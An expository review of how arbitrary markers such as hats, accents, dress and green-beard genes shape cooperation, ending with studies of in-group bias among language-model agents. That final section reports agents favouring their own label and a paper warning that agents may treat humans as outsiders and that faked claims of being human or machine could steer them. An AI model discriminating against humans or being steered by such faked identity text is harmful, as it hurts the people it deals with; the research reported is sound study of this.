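In the reinforcement-learning model of Ozaita and colleagues, an agent chooses an action with probability p and compares its payoff with an aspiration level A. The difference, divided by the largest difference that the game's payoffs allow, is the stimulus s, which lies between −1 and 1. The agent then updates p for the action it has just taken:

- if s is positive or zero, p becomes p + (1 − p) × l × s;
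- if s is negative, p becomes p + p × l × s.

Here l is the learning rate. With an aspiration of 0, matching gives a stimulus of 1 and failing to match gives −0.5. An agent with p = 0.5 and l = 0.2 moves to 0.6 after a match and to 0.45 after a failure.

In the original model, each agent has separate probabilities for blue and yellow partners, which lead to separate conventions if aspirations are moderate. Nobody can observe real people's aspirations, so the experiment also tested whether those aspirations were moderate.

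Ozaita and colleagues then simplified the model, giving each agent one probability that it uses with everyone. They simulated each group a thousand times, tuning the learning rate to that group, and compared the results with how often the participants matched in the first 40 rounds. The simplified model fitted better than the original.

The reason is probably that an agent with a single rule can use every encounter to learn it. In a group of ten without preferential matching, a player meets their own colour in four rounds out of nine, or about 18 times in 40 rounds. An agent with two rules therefore has about 18 rounds to learn one and 22 to learn the other, while an agent with one rule has all 40. A group that uses the hats must also settle on an action for two blues, for two yellows and for a mixed pair. This earns it nothing extra, because a group in which everyone chooses the same action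 already gets the full point in every round.

The better fit is weaker evidence about how people learn, because Ozaita and colleagues tuned the learning rate to the same data. A different rule, such as copying the majority of recent partners, might fit just as well. The comparison does support the claim that participants treated the two hats alike.

### Why the shapes worked and the hats did not

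The two results conflict less than they seem to. Efferson et al. found that a marker stayed meaningless if players could not change it or if the two halves had the same payoffs. Ozaita and colleagues combined these conditions, with fixed hats and the same payoffs for everyone. When Efferson et al. equalised the payoffs, their players also converged on one behaviour.

A single norm was in fact available in both experiments. If all ten of Efferson et al.'s players had always chosen A, every pair would have matched, and the first half of the players would have earned 41 points and the second half 21, or 31 on average. That is more than the 27.5 that players earned with the help of their shapes, and not far below the 33 that perfect markers would allow. Anybody who deviated would have earned 1. But the second half would have earned 41 points by matching on B instead, so neither half had much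 reason to give way. The markers helped people who were already divided, though agreeing on A would have helped them more. In the hat experiment, a single action gave everyone the highest possible payoff, so nobody had a reason to hold out.

A randomly assigned marker can acquire meaning in a game where players do best by acting differently from each other. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination*, Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis (2002) randomly gave half their players a red label and half a blue one, then had them play the Hawk–Dove game. A player who chooses Hawk takes the larger share from one who chooses Dove, but two Hawks do badly, so each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Identical strangers have no way to decide who should give way, but players with different colours can use the colours to decide. The players developed a convention that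 favoured one colour. When they later had the option of cooperating, members of the disadvantaged colour cooperated with one another.

The experiments also differed in what players could do with a marker. Efferson et al.'s players chose their behaviour before meeting a partner and used shapes only to influence whom they met. In the hat experiment, participants could not choose partners and could use the hat only to choose an action. Neither study varied this feature alone, so its contribution is unknown.

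Ozaita and colleagues themselves note a further difference, which is how marker and norm first become linked. In the theory of McElreath and colleagues, migration creates the link. Efferson et al. mixed their players in every period, while the hat experiment began with no link and had no migration. A link might also come from whom people copy. In the social-learning experiments of *Copy the In-group*, participants belonged to arbitrary groups. When they saw one other person in each round, 71 per cent of their agreements were with members of their own group, compared with 56 per cent when they saw four. Such copying keeps a behaviour inside the group where it started, though apparently less well when people can observe more people.

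### Groups made from almost nothing

In coordination games, both players gain by reading the marker correctly, but psychologists and economists have more often asked whether people will give something up for a stranger who shares their label. In the minimal-group experiments that Henri Tajfel and colleagues began around 1970, experimenters sort people by a trivial criterion, such as a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and then have them divide money between others. People tend to favour their own group. Chen and Li (2008) also formed groups from painting preferences and found that membership affected how charitable and envious people were towards another player, and how they returned good and bad treatment.

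People may show this kind of favouritism because they like their own group or because they expect something in return. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review, describes a test by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues. People dividing money favoured their own group when they also depended on what others gave them, but not when they received a fixed payment. If they had simply liked their own group, they should have favoured it in both cases.

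*Group membership, team preferences and expectations* reports a similar result from a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. Group membership consistently raised cooperation only when it was common knowledge, meaning that both players knew each other's group and knew that the other knew it. When one player had information the other lacked, the effect was inconsistent. The experimenters tried three methods of creating minimal groups, and one produced no group identity.

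Other evidence suggests that bias can persist after people stop expecting anything in return. In *Increased complexity of social category markers leads to diverse rule-based categorizations*, participants played a game in which they could "zap" other players, who carried arbitrary colours. Participants favoured players of similar colours throughout when there were two or several distinct colours, but this bias faded when the colours formed a continuous gradient. In the team's earlier work, bias persisted even when all players behaved alike. Participants responded to other players' colour as well as their behaviour.

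*Discrimination in the laboratory* (2015), a meta-analysis of 447 results from 77 studies, found significant discrimination between groups in roughly a third of cases. It was strongest between socially or geographically distinct groups, followed by groups created in the laboratory, and weaker between ethnic or national groups. By contrast, *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* describes favouritism as strongest for naturally occurring identities, particularly political ones. Real groups may be too varied for one ranking. People may also hold back from ethnic discrimination when they know that researchers are watching, but not from discrimination between groups based on a preference for Klee.

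*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which 18,411 participants cooperated more with people from their own nation than with foreigners. The bias was similar in size across nations and appeared whether decisions were private or public. But nationality comes with stereotypes and a history, so this result cannot show how a label without them would affect cooperation.

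### How a group forms, and when its boundary fades

Working together may change how a group's members treat outsiders. In *Why trust out-groups?*, Pan and Houser (2019) assigned people to one of two groups, only one of which required its members to share and exchange. Members of both groups then played a trust game in which investors could not see how much effort trustees had made. In some sessions investors could punish trustees they suspected of defecting, an option that mattered to investors from the group that had not shared. In an earlier experiment, Pan and Houser (2013) found that collaborative work reduced discrimination against outsiders.

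This is surprising if one assumes that loyalty to a group reduces loyalty to everyone else. Perhaps people who have found strangers in their group reliable come to expect more from strangers in general. If so, a marker would matter least to people whose own group had been most reliable.

Group boundaries can also fade while the labels stay the same. In *Dynamic remodeling of in-group bias during the 2008 presidential election*, Rand, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2009) recruited 395 Democrats in public places in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each received six dollars to divide with an anonymous Democrat, knowing only whether that person had supported Barack Obama or Hillary Clinton in the party's primary. The experimenters doubled whatever the participant gave, as in a donation game with b = 2c, except that the recipient could give nothing back.

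Before the party's convention in late August, men gave more to supporters of their own candidate.

| Men before the convention | Gift to own candidate's supporter | Gift to other candidate's supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Obama supporters | $3.18 | $1.88 |
| Clinton supporters | $2.92 | $0.77 |

Clinton had conceded in early June, but the bias was still present in mid-August. It was no longer significant in the first days of September, after the convention. Women showed no significant bias at any point.

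The gap closed because men gave less to their own side (p = 0.013), while their gifts to supporters of the rival candidate hardly changed (p = 0.78). The end of the division made these men less generous overall, and since the experimenters doubled every gift, the recipients lost more than the givers gained.

The study is limited because its participants came from one city and different people took part each time. The Republican convention and the choice of Sarah Palin as its vice-presidential candidate came at about the same time, so the Democrats' show of unity may not have caused the change. Among Obama's male supporters, a trace of the bias may have remained (p = 0.07). But the pattern appeared again in a larger study of the 2016 election. Dunham, Arechar and Rand, in *From foe to friend and back again*, used similar giving games with 3,958 people and found that bias among Democrats stayed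 high until the convention and disappeared shortly afterwards. Republicans showed a different pattern.

### Labels in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Experiments in which people give to strangers who cannot respond are weak evidence about games in which partners can retaliate. In a 2017 working paper, Li and Liu used Klee and Kandinsky paintings to form groups, then had people play blocks of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner in each block and a fixed chance that each round would be followed by another. Cooperation within groups became higher than cooperation between groups as the experiment went on, and it was steadier when another round was more likely.

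Hajikhameneh, Kimbrough and Stoddard (2023), in *Do Individualists and Collectivists Cooperate Differently?*, found much less. They assigned 192 students to groups of twelve. In half the sessions, group members could chat while they put a set of pictures in order; in the others they worked alone. Each student then played 16 matches, each with a new partner, some with members of their own group and some with outsiders. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so matches lasted four rounds on average. Mutual cooperation paid each player 40 points and mutual defection 25. If only one player cooperated, that player got 12 points and the defector got 45 in some matches and 65 in others.

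Before each match, students picked a strategy from a menu of twenty for each kind of partner and payoff. They chose to always defect 2.1 percentage points more often against outsiders, and chose a strategy that cooperates in the first round 3 points less often. Cutting the reward for defecting alone from 65 to 45 had far larger effects, of 8.1 and 12.9 points. Working as a group beforehand made no significant difference, perhaps because the students wrote only 2.6 lines of chat each.

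The payoffs may explain why the labels did so little. With four rounds on average, two tit-for-tat players expect 160 points each, and two defectors expect 100 each. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector expects 120 or 140, depending on the reward for defecting alone, and the tit-for-tat player expects 87. Tit-for-tat therefore does better than constant defection if at least 25 per cent of partners play it at the lower reward, or 39 per cent at the higher one. Even with the higher reward, about half of the chosen strategies cooperated at the start. If students' expectations of their partners were roughly right, a difference of three percentage points between groups would not have moved them across either threshold. A label should matter more where people's confidence that strangers will cooperate is close to the threshold.

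Camera and Hohl (2021), in *Group-identity and long-run cooperation*, studied cooperation without the protection of a fixed partner. They randomly assigned people to groups with different colours and strengthened the groups with a cooperative task in fixed pairs. The participants then played an indefinitely repeated dilemma as strangers within a large population. They could see a partner's colour but not the partner's past behaviour. Although colour was the only information they had about a partner, they treated the two colours alike. Colour did not predict how a partner would behave, and players did not need it to sustain cooperation, because the game was long enough for universal cooperation to be an equilibrium.

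Expectations tied to a label can build up over time. In *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas*, participants' favouritism towards their own group grew over 20 rounds. Much of it appeared when they changed groups after round ten, and the effect was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for what they expected others to contribute.

People can also generalise from a single bad partner. Chang, Abascal and Baldassarri (2026), in *Trust over repeated interactions*, paired 1,255 White Americans with a White or a Latino partner in a trust game and then let them choose a partner for a second round. Participants treated badly by a Latino partner were less likely to choose another Latino partner. Their choices fit the models in which a whole group shares one reputation.

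### Freedom to fake

Hardly any experiments with people combine a repeated dilemma with an arbitrary marker that players can fake. Efferson et al. let players choose their markers but gave them no reason to deceive. Hajikhameneh and colleagues and Camera and Hohl ran dilemma experiments in which players had a reason to deceive, but the computer always displayed the true label. These dilemma experiments can show whether people trust a marker, but not whether people would still trust it if cheats could display it too.

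The missing test, in which outsiders can fake a group's label, would be easy to build from existing designs. Suppose that group members play tit-for-tat with one another and defect against outsiders, with the payoffs of Hajikhameneh and colleagues and the higher reward for defecting alone. An outsider who shows the true label would expect 100 points per match. One who fakes the group's label would expect 140 by always defecting and 160 by cooperating. In a single round, the faker would earn 65 points by defecting and 40 by cooperating. If people calculate as the theory assumes, they should fake labels to cheat when matches are short and to cooperate when matches are long.

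The closest experiments so far used an invented "alien language". In *An experimental study of social selection and frequency of interaction*, participants exchanged messages in this language while playing an anonymous game in which they could give resources away. When the experimenters divided them into teams, giving to team-mates was advantageous and giving to opponents was not. Players who met their team-mates often enough could recognise them by how they wrote. *Cooperation, social selection, and language change*, a thesis on the same line of experiments, reports that the language split into "dialects" only when teams competed and team-mates had a minimum amount of contact with each other.

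Nobody assigned these markers, and the players had a reason to refuse outsiders. An opponent who learned to write like the other team would presumably have received its gifts, as the mimics in Nettle and Dunbar's simulation did. But the experiment varied competition and contact, not the ease of imitation, so it does not show how long a dialect would last once opponents tried to copy it.

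## Accents, dress and recognition genes: observations outside the laboratory

A dialect keeps cheats out for longer if it is hard to copy, and real accents offer some evidence on how hard that is. In *The Evolution of Tag-Based Cooperation in Humans*, the anthropologist Emma Cohen (2012) listed the properties a marker needs to guide cooperation among strangers. Above all, people must notice it easily, acquire it with little effort and find it hard to fake. Badges and hairstyles are easy to fake, but Cohen argued that accent meets all the requirements.

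### How hard an accent is to fake

Children pick up an accent without trying. French newborns tend to cry with a rising melody and German newborns with a falling one, matching the speech they heard before birth. At six to eight months, American and Japanese infants are equally good at telling the American "l" from "r". By ten to twelve months, the Americans have improved and the Japanese have got worse.

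Adults who learn a new language usually keep a foreign accent. Linguists disagree about whether native pronunciation must be learned during a critical period in childhood, but Cohen's argument doesn't depend on the answer. An adult who lives among local speakers for years may come to sound like them, but a cheat who wants to take help once and leave can't spend years preparing. Accent therefore comes close to the signal that theory requires, one that takes far more effort to mimic than honest members need to produce it.

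Cohen had mostly indirect evidence on whether listeners detect fake accents. Some speakers had fooled listeners in phonetics experiments, but the experimenters had often picked those speakers for their good pronunciation. Goodman, Crema and colleagues, including Cohen, tested the question directly in *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* (2024). Speakers of seven accents from Britain and Ireland recorded sentences and then imitated recordings of the other accents. The researchers chose the most convincing imitations and mixed them with an equal number of genuine recordings, each about two seconds long. Nearly a thousand listeners then judged whether the speakers were faking.

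Of 12,290 judgements, 62 per cent were correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Estimated accuracy was between 62 and 73 per cent for people who spoke the accent and between 56 and 65 per cent for everyone else.

A simple calculation shows what such accuracy is worth. Suppose people play a single donation game, help anyone whose accent they judge genuine, and judge genuine and fake accents correctly with the same probability a. Honest members give and receive help in a fraction a of their encounters, so they earn a(b − c). A rare mimic gets help only when its partner makes a mistake, so it earns (1 − a)b. The mimic does worse if

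a > b/(2b − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, honest members earn more than mimics only if listeners are right more than 60 per cent of the time. At 62 per cent, honest members earn 1.24 and mimics 1.14. At 68 per cent, near the middle of the range for native speakers, the payoffs are 1.36 and 0.96. If b is only 1.5 times c, the threshold rises to 75 per cent, just above that range. Real mimics could practise for longer than these volunteers, but real listeners would also hear more than two seconds of speech.

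Listeners from Belfast, Dublin, Glasgow and north-east England did better than those from the south of England. Goodman and colleagues suggest that centuries of tension with the south-east made people in those places pay more attention to who was an outsider. Seven accents are too few to test this, and the team's check on whether a region's ethnic diversity predicted its listeners' accuracy was inconclusive.

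Arne Traulsen and Julián García raised a different objection in a comment published with Cohen's article. They argued that every marker is eventually faked, so cooperators must also be able to establish a new one quickly. Adults find an accent hard to change, which makes it difficult for cheats to learn but also difficult for cooperators to replace once it has been faked. People can exaggerate their accent, as Welsh speakers did in a 1977 experiment when an aggressive English interviewer questioned them. But accents change over generations, far more slowly than the dialects that defeated mimics in Nettle and Dunbar's simulation.

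Accent may also have been less useful in the small societies where Cohen thinks it first guided cooperation. In another comment, Quentin Atkinson pointed out that Vanuatu has more than 100 languages in an area less than half the size of Belgium, so people there can recognise many of their neighbours as outsiders by language alone. Atkinson thought accent might have become more important after the rise of farming, when large populations came to share a language and had to deal regularly with strangers.

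### Whether people help those who sound like them

Preferences for familiar speech appear early. In experiments by Katherine Kinzler and colleagues, which Cohen reviews, ten-month-olds preferred to take a toy from a speaker of their own language. Five-year-olds in the United States preferred a child with a native accent as a friend, and accent influenced their choice more than race did. But a child gives up nothing by choosing a friend from a picture, and a foreign accent may suggest that the speaker is less fluent.

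*The development of tag-based cooperation via a socially acquired trait* (Cohen and Haun, 2013) reports a study of 479 children aged five to ten in four Brazilian towns. Each child saw two identical puppets on a screen. One spoke with the local accent and the other with the accent of Madeira, both native accents of Portuguese. The child then chose between two ways of sharing sweets.

| Trial | If the child chose the local puppet | If the child chose the Madeiran puppet | Chose the local puppet |
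|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Child 1, puppet 1 | Child 1, puppet 1 | 57% |
| Costly | Child 1, puppet 1 | Child 2, puppet 1 | 17% |
| Unequal | Child 1, puppet 1 | Child 1, puppet 2 | 45% |

The children slightly favoured the local accent when it made no difference to their own share, but most abandoned it for one extra sweet. These results come from the 286 children who passed a check on whether they had followed the game. Among all 451 with usable answers, 53 per cent chose the puppet with the local accent when their own share was unaffected, which could easily be chance (p = 0.22).

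In the costly trial, a child who chose the local puppet gave up one sweet so that the puppet could have one, which made the benefit equal to the cost. No marker strategy described so far could spread when the two are equal. The result shows that the children's preference was weak, but not whether they would have given up one sweet to give a local speaker three.

For adults, even this much evidence is scarce. Many studies have found that accent affects how people rate a speaker's character and trustworthiness, but listeners risk nothing by giving a rating. Goodman and colleagues propose economic games as the next step.

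### Ear ornaments at a tribal border

Dress is much easier to copy than speech, so it suits the account of McElreath and colleagues, in which nobody gains by displaying the wrong marker. They predicted that markers would be most informative where groups with different norms meet. Some of the most detailed data on such a border come from the archaeologist Ian Hodder's *Opretholdelse af gruppeidentitet i Baringo-distriktet i det vestlige Kenya*, a Danish article on how groups around Lake Baringo in Kenya maintain their identities.

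Hodder visited more than 400 camps of three peoples, the Tugen, Njemps and Pokot, and mapped their belongings. South and west of the lake, women's ear ornaments, woven drinking cups and shields all changed abruptly at the Tugen-Njemps border. These differences had lasted at least 80 years, although the two peoples were in constant contact. Most people near the border had relatives by marriage on the other side, and many had partners there who looked after some of their cattle.

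The abrupt change fits the prediction about markers, but the evidence on norms fits it less well. Hodder found only slight differences between the Tugen and the Njemps in customs such as bride price and punishments, and people who crossed the border adapted to them easily. Membership did provide protection. When Turkana raiders stole a Pokot family's cattle in 1977, 150 Pokot warriors set out the next day to recover them, without success. Hodder concluded that people displayed their membership most clearly where they competed for grazing and might need such help.

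The sharpness of the borders varied roughly as this explanation requires.

| Border | Competition | Dress and ornaments |
|---|---|---|
| Tugen and Njemps, south and west of the lake | Dense population, similar economies, recent raids | Sharp break |
| Pokot and Njemps, Mukutan area | Pokot recently arrived, pressure growing, no recent fighting | Distinct, though camps are mixed |
| Pokot and both neighbours, north of the lake | Fishing and good pasture ease the pressure | Many women wear items from both sides |

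Marriages and cattle partnerships were about as common across the blurred borders as across the sharp one, so differences in contact cannot explain the pattern. But the Pokot were on one side of every blurred border, and they moved camp more often than the other groups. Hodder acknowledged that this alone could make their borders less distinct. Hodder (1991) later described earlier work on the decorated calabashes of the Njemps as quick and "from the outside".

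In Baringo, the ornaments were easy to copy, but this did not let free riders in, probably because wearing them was not enough to get protection. A family that wanted to change tribe had to negotiate with the elders of the new one and usually provide a bull for a feast. It normally changed its dress only after the new tribe had accepted it. A woman who married into another tribe often wore her old dress again when she visited her parents.

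### Reading strangers in Madagascar

A map of ornaments does not show whether people use them to identify strangers. Bell and Paegle (2021), in *Ethnic Markers and How to Find Them*, note that ethnographers often assign markers to groups, but that predicting an individual's group from style is harder. They propose a method for checking separately whether a marker is present, whether people recognise it and how it passes from person to person.

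In *Ethnic Markers without Ethnic Conflict*, Tucker, Ringen and colleagues (2021) tested whether people in south-western Madagascar could recognise strangers' ethnic groups. The Masikoro are known as farmers, the Mikea as forest foragers and the Vezo as fishers, but they share a language, trade with one another and often intermarry. The researchers showed villagers photographs of people from villages at least 65 kilometres away and asked them to sort the strangers by group.

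Villagers identified strangers' groups correctly 65 per cent of the time when the strangers wore everyday clothes, against 33 per cent for guessing, and 80 per cent of the time when the strangers had deliberately posed as members of their own group. When villagers had to choose between two groups for people photographed on market day, they were right only 59 per cent of the time, little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers had expected people to mark themselves most clearly at the weekly market, where buyers need to know who sells fish and who sells maize.

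In a fourth experiment, villagers imagined going to a distant region to work in a team of six, with double pay for the team that cooperated best. They picked the five strangers they would most like to work with and the five they would least like. They were about as likely to reject a member of their own group as to choose one (difference in probability −0.03, 90 per cent interval −0.28 to 0.23). No pay depended on the answers, and the interval is wide enough to include a moderate bias in either direction.

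A separate survey found little cultural difference between the three groups. People could read one another's markers, but the markers did not follow a clear boundary between norms, and people did not use them to choose partners. McElreath and colleagues' model would not predict this. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the markers may have had another function when the groups first formed. Local histories trace the groups to different relations with precolonial kings: the Masikoro paid them tribute, the Mikea hid from them in the forest, and the Vezo escaped by sea.

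The model fits some other places better than others. Tucker and colleagues cite Handley and Mathew's work on four East African herding peoples, among whom culture differed more between ethnic groups than between subgroups of the same one. In the Puno region of Peru, however, Quechua and Aymara speakers live in the same villages, and the language divide does not match economic, political or religious differences. *Limited Scope for Group Coordination in Stylistic Variations of Kolam Art*, a study of South Indian decorative drawing, also describes the field evidence linking styles to groups as more ambiguous than the evidence from models and laboratory experiments.

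### Other reasons to cooperate

Even where people with the same marker cooperate more, the marker may not be the reason. Children learn their accent from the people around them, so speakers with the same accent are more likely to be related and to live near each other. They are also more likely to have acquaintances in common, so cheating risks a bad reputation. Atkinson suggested that accent could be useful as a measure of how much two people's social networks overlap.

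Punishment can produce the same correlation. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* notes that some markers may persist only because people punish those who lack them. One Tugen woman told Hodder that the local chief had instructed women to wear tribal dress so that people would recognise them as friends in wartime. If the same authorities also punish theft within the tribe, dress and honesty will be correlated even if nobody uses dress to decide whom to trust.

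Some of the studies remove part of this confusion. Tucker and colleagues used photographs of strangers, which excluded acquaintance and reputation, and found no preference for one's own group. Cohen and Haun's puppets looked identical and had no history, so they differed mainly in accent, and the preference was small. Neither study gave people a real chance to help someone at a cost smaller than the benefit, so neither measures how much cooperation a marker produces by itself in the situation the theory describes.

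### Green beards in ants and amoebae

Biologists can sometimes separate a marker from kinship more cleanly, because they can compare individuals that differ at a known gene. In 1998 Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross described a green beard in the red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*. The gene they studied, Gp-9, has two versions, B and b. In colonies with several queens, all the egg-laying queens carry one copy of each. When a queen with two copies of B begins to reproduce, workers kill her, mainly those that carry b. The workers seem to recognise her by an odour that can rub off on other ants.

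This green beard works by harming outsiders instead of helping members. Killing BB queens leaves more of the colony's reproduction to queens that carry b. Females with two copies of b die young, so b cannot take over completely. Both versions remain in the population, and the odour continues to distinguish them.

Geneticists reported in 2013 that Gp-9 lies in a block of several hundred genes that ants inherit together, because rearrangements of the chromosome prevent the two versions from recombining. The odour, its recognition and the killing may therefore depend on different genes within the block. This matches Hamilton's idea of a tight cluster of genes. Recombination, which usually separates a marker from a behaviour, cannot do so here. A mutation could still disable the killing and leave the odour intact, but Traulsen and Nowak note that genetic constraints seem to prevent this.

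In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a single gene, *csaA*, supplies both the marker and the means of recognising it. The amoebae live separately until food runs out, and then thousands gather into one body. About a fifth of them die to form a stalk, which lifts the others as spores. The gene encodes a surface protein that sticks to the same protein on other cells. This is how carriers recognise each other, and it also brings them into the group.

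David Queller and colleagues tested this in 2003 by mixing normal cells with mutants that lacked the csaA gene. Since the cells differed mainly in that gene, general relatedness could not explain the outcome. On a smooth laboratory surface, the mutants got into the group and produced more than their share of spores, because the normal cells contributed more to the stalk. On soil, where the cells have more trouble staying together, the group left many of the mutants behind and the normal cells did better.

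Traulsen and Nowak say that cheating is impossible here because the same adhesion provides both the marker and the help. That is true of joining the group, since a cell cannot display a sticky protein without sticking. But adhesion does not force the cell to help form the stalk. Biologists have found mimics, mutants with changes in other genes, that join the group but contribute less than their share to the stalk.

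## Populations of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that sends a language model a written description of its situation, called the prompt, and acts on the model's reply. An experimenter can give an agent a marker by adding a word such as "Blue" to the prompt. The experimenter can also hide the word, change it or invent the agent's entire past, whereas a field researcher cannot control people's accents or histories in this way. But the models have learned from large amounts of human writing, much of it about loyalty to groups, so even an invented label may not be meaningless to them.

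### Blue and Gold

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the effect of a group label from the effect of how agents with that label had behaved. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models, using about 4,400 small societies. The standard society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of the gifts it gave and received. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions.

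These decisions came in two versions. In the version without a stake, the agent split ten points between two candidates, one from each group, and received nothing itself. In the version with a stake, it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the candidate from the agent's own group minus the points given to the other, so a split of 7 and 3 scores 4.

| Model | Effect of label alone, costless | Effect of label alone, with stake | Added by history, costless | Added by history, with stake |
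|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a label effect of more than 3 points when they could not keep points for themselves. When they could, their median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. Part of the original effect came from a sentence in the prompt telling agents that they would receive nothing either way. When Chen deleted it, the share of agents giving all ten points to one candidate fell from more than half to a quarter.

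With a stake, history mattered more than the label for 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. After ten rounds, agents built on gpt-4.1-mini favoured a newcomer with their own label over one with the other label, although neither had played before. History accounted for about 3.5 points of the difference.

In Chen's task, the giver loses one point and the recipient gains one. In donation-game terms, b equals c, so a society that gives freely ends up with no more points in total than one that gives nothing. The task can show whom agents help, but not whether a marker lets them gain from cooperating.

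### Following what the group does

To find out what the agents learned from their history, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with invented ones, in four versions. In the first, each group favoured its own members; in the second, everyone split evenly; in the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In the fourth, each group favoured its own members, but the insider the agent could choose had been stingy to the agent and the outsider generous. The table shows the favouritism in each version when agents had a stake and could recognise the candidates by name but saw no labels.

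| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

On all fifteen OpenAI models, agents favoured the other group after watching their own group do so. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the norm they have observed, use the label to extend it to strangers, and set it aside when they know an individual's record. The last point did not hold for the four smallest OpenAI models, which preferred the stingy insider. Gpt-6-astra followed the invented histories closely, but in the live societies it split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. It had opened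 every live game with an even split, so that was the only norm it saw there. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own.

When Chen hid the labels and also gave the candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models. An agent that still favours its group after the labels disappear may therefore remember who belonged to it.

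Knowing how individuals have behaved would limit what a mimic could gain. On 14 of the 15 models, agents gave nothing to a member of their own group who had been caught cheating, while their treatment of uninvolved members changed by less than a point. By contrast, people in the trust experiment by Chang and colleagues became warier of a whole ethnic group after one bad partner. Most of the models also distinguished members with a good record from those with only the label. When dividing points between an established member and a newcomer, 11 models gave the established member about 9 and the newcomer about 1. Agents could change groups openly but could not display a false label, so Chen did not test mimicry itself.

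The results depend partly on how the prompt is worded. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect on gpt-4.1-mini fell from 3.77 points to −0.10. On the nine stronger OpenAI models, the effect persisted under all four wordings Chen tried. Each figure comes from only four to eight societies, though the differences between conditions are mostly large.

### Minimal groups among machines

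Earlier studies drew stronger conclusions about labels. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) ran societies of 20 agents for 500 turns on six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Half the agents were labelled Kappa and half Tilon. At each turn the program picked a partner at random, and the agent could compliment it, cooperate with it, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Each action changed a trust score that began at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

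When the labels were hidden, average trust in the two groups differed by less than 0.01. When they were visible, agents on all six models trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100, and the gap was still widening at turn 500. The program put the trust scores back into the agents' prompts, so small differences in treatment built up. Agents chose different targets but did not choose hostile actions more often overall, and Lee points out that an audit that counts types of action would miss this.

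In this simulation, the "cooperate" action raises trust, and the agent gives up nothing by choosing it. Lee also ran a version in which agents could cooperate or offer alliances on only two of every ten turns. The bias shrank in all six models, from 0.100 to 0.062 in Qwen3 and from 0.033 to 0.009 in Llama. Lee had not expected scarcity to reduce it, based on theories of competition between human groups. The result fits Chen's finding that labels matter less when generosity means giving something up. However, the program also turned cooperative moves beyond the limit into neutral ones, which would reduce any difference between groups.

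A later paper by Lee used a single allocation and reported that agents reproduce the minimal-group bias found in people. Chen notes that the agent gave up nothing in this allocation, and that the same was true in every other published minimal-group study of language models that Chen could find. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that identity also affects how far agents conform to their peers.

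*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) examines the distinction between agents and humans, which already exists outside the experiment. It starts from the minimal-group allocation task and warns that agents may treat other agents as their own group and humans as outsiders, depending on who they believe they are dealing with. If that belief affects an agent's behaviour, anyone who can change the belief can change the behaviour, and text claiming to come from a human or a machine is very easy to fake.

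### Has a label raised cooperation in a repeated dilemma?

No published study appears to have shown that an arbitrary marker raises cooperation among language-model agents in a repeated dilemma. The closest experiment is in Tonini and Galke's *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025). Six agents, all using the same small model, played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs and could leave a match early. In one condition there were no teams. In the others, the agents formed two teams of three and played either only the other team or everyone. The table shows how often they cooperated.

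| Model | No teams | Two teams, only opponents meet | Two teams, everyone meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Agents running on Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most when they met both team-mates and opponents, mainly because they cooperated with team-mates. But the team label was not arbitrary, since the prompt told agents to seek the highest group score. With these payoffs, that goal removes the dilemma within a team for an agent that cares only about its team's total. Cooperating earns the pair 6 points instead of 5 if the team-mate cooperates, and 5 instead of 2 if it defects. Tonini and Galke did not include a condition with team names but no shared score, which would have isolated the label's effect.

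An empty signal has raised cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave agents a score from 0 to 100 per cent for similarity to the other player. When the prompt did not mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected almost every time. When it did, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0 per cent to always cooperating at 100 per cent, and reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 per cent.

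The reasoning behind this resembles the assortment rule. If an agent believes that the other player would also defect with probability r if it switched to defection, it should cooperate in the donation game when rb > c. In Kundu and colleagues' game, r must exceed one half. Philosophers disagree about whether a player should count on a correlation that its own choice doesn't cause. GPT-5.4 mini generally treated the other player's decision as independent and defected at every score.

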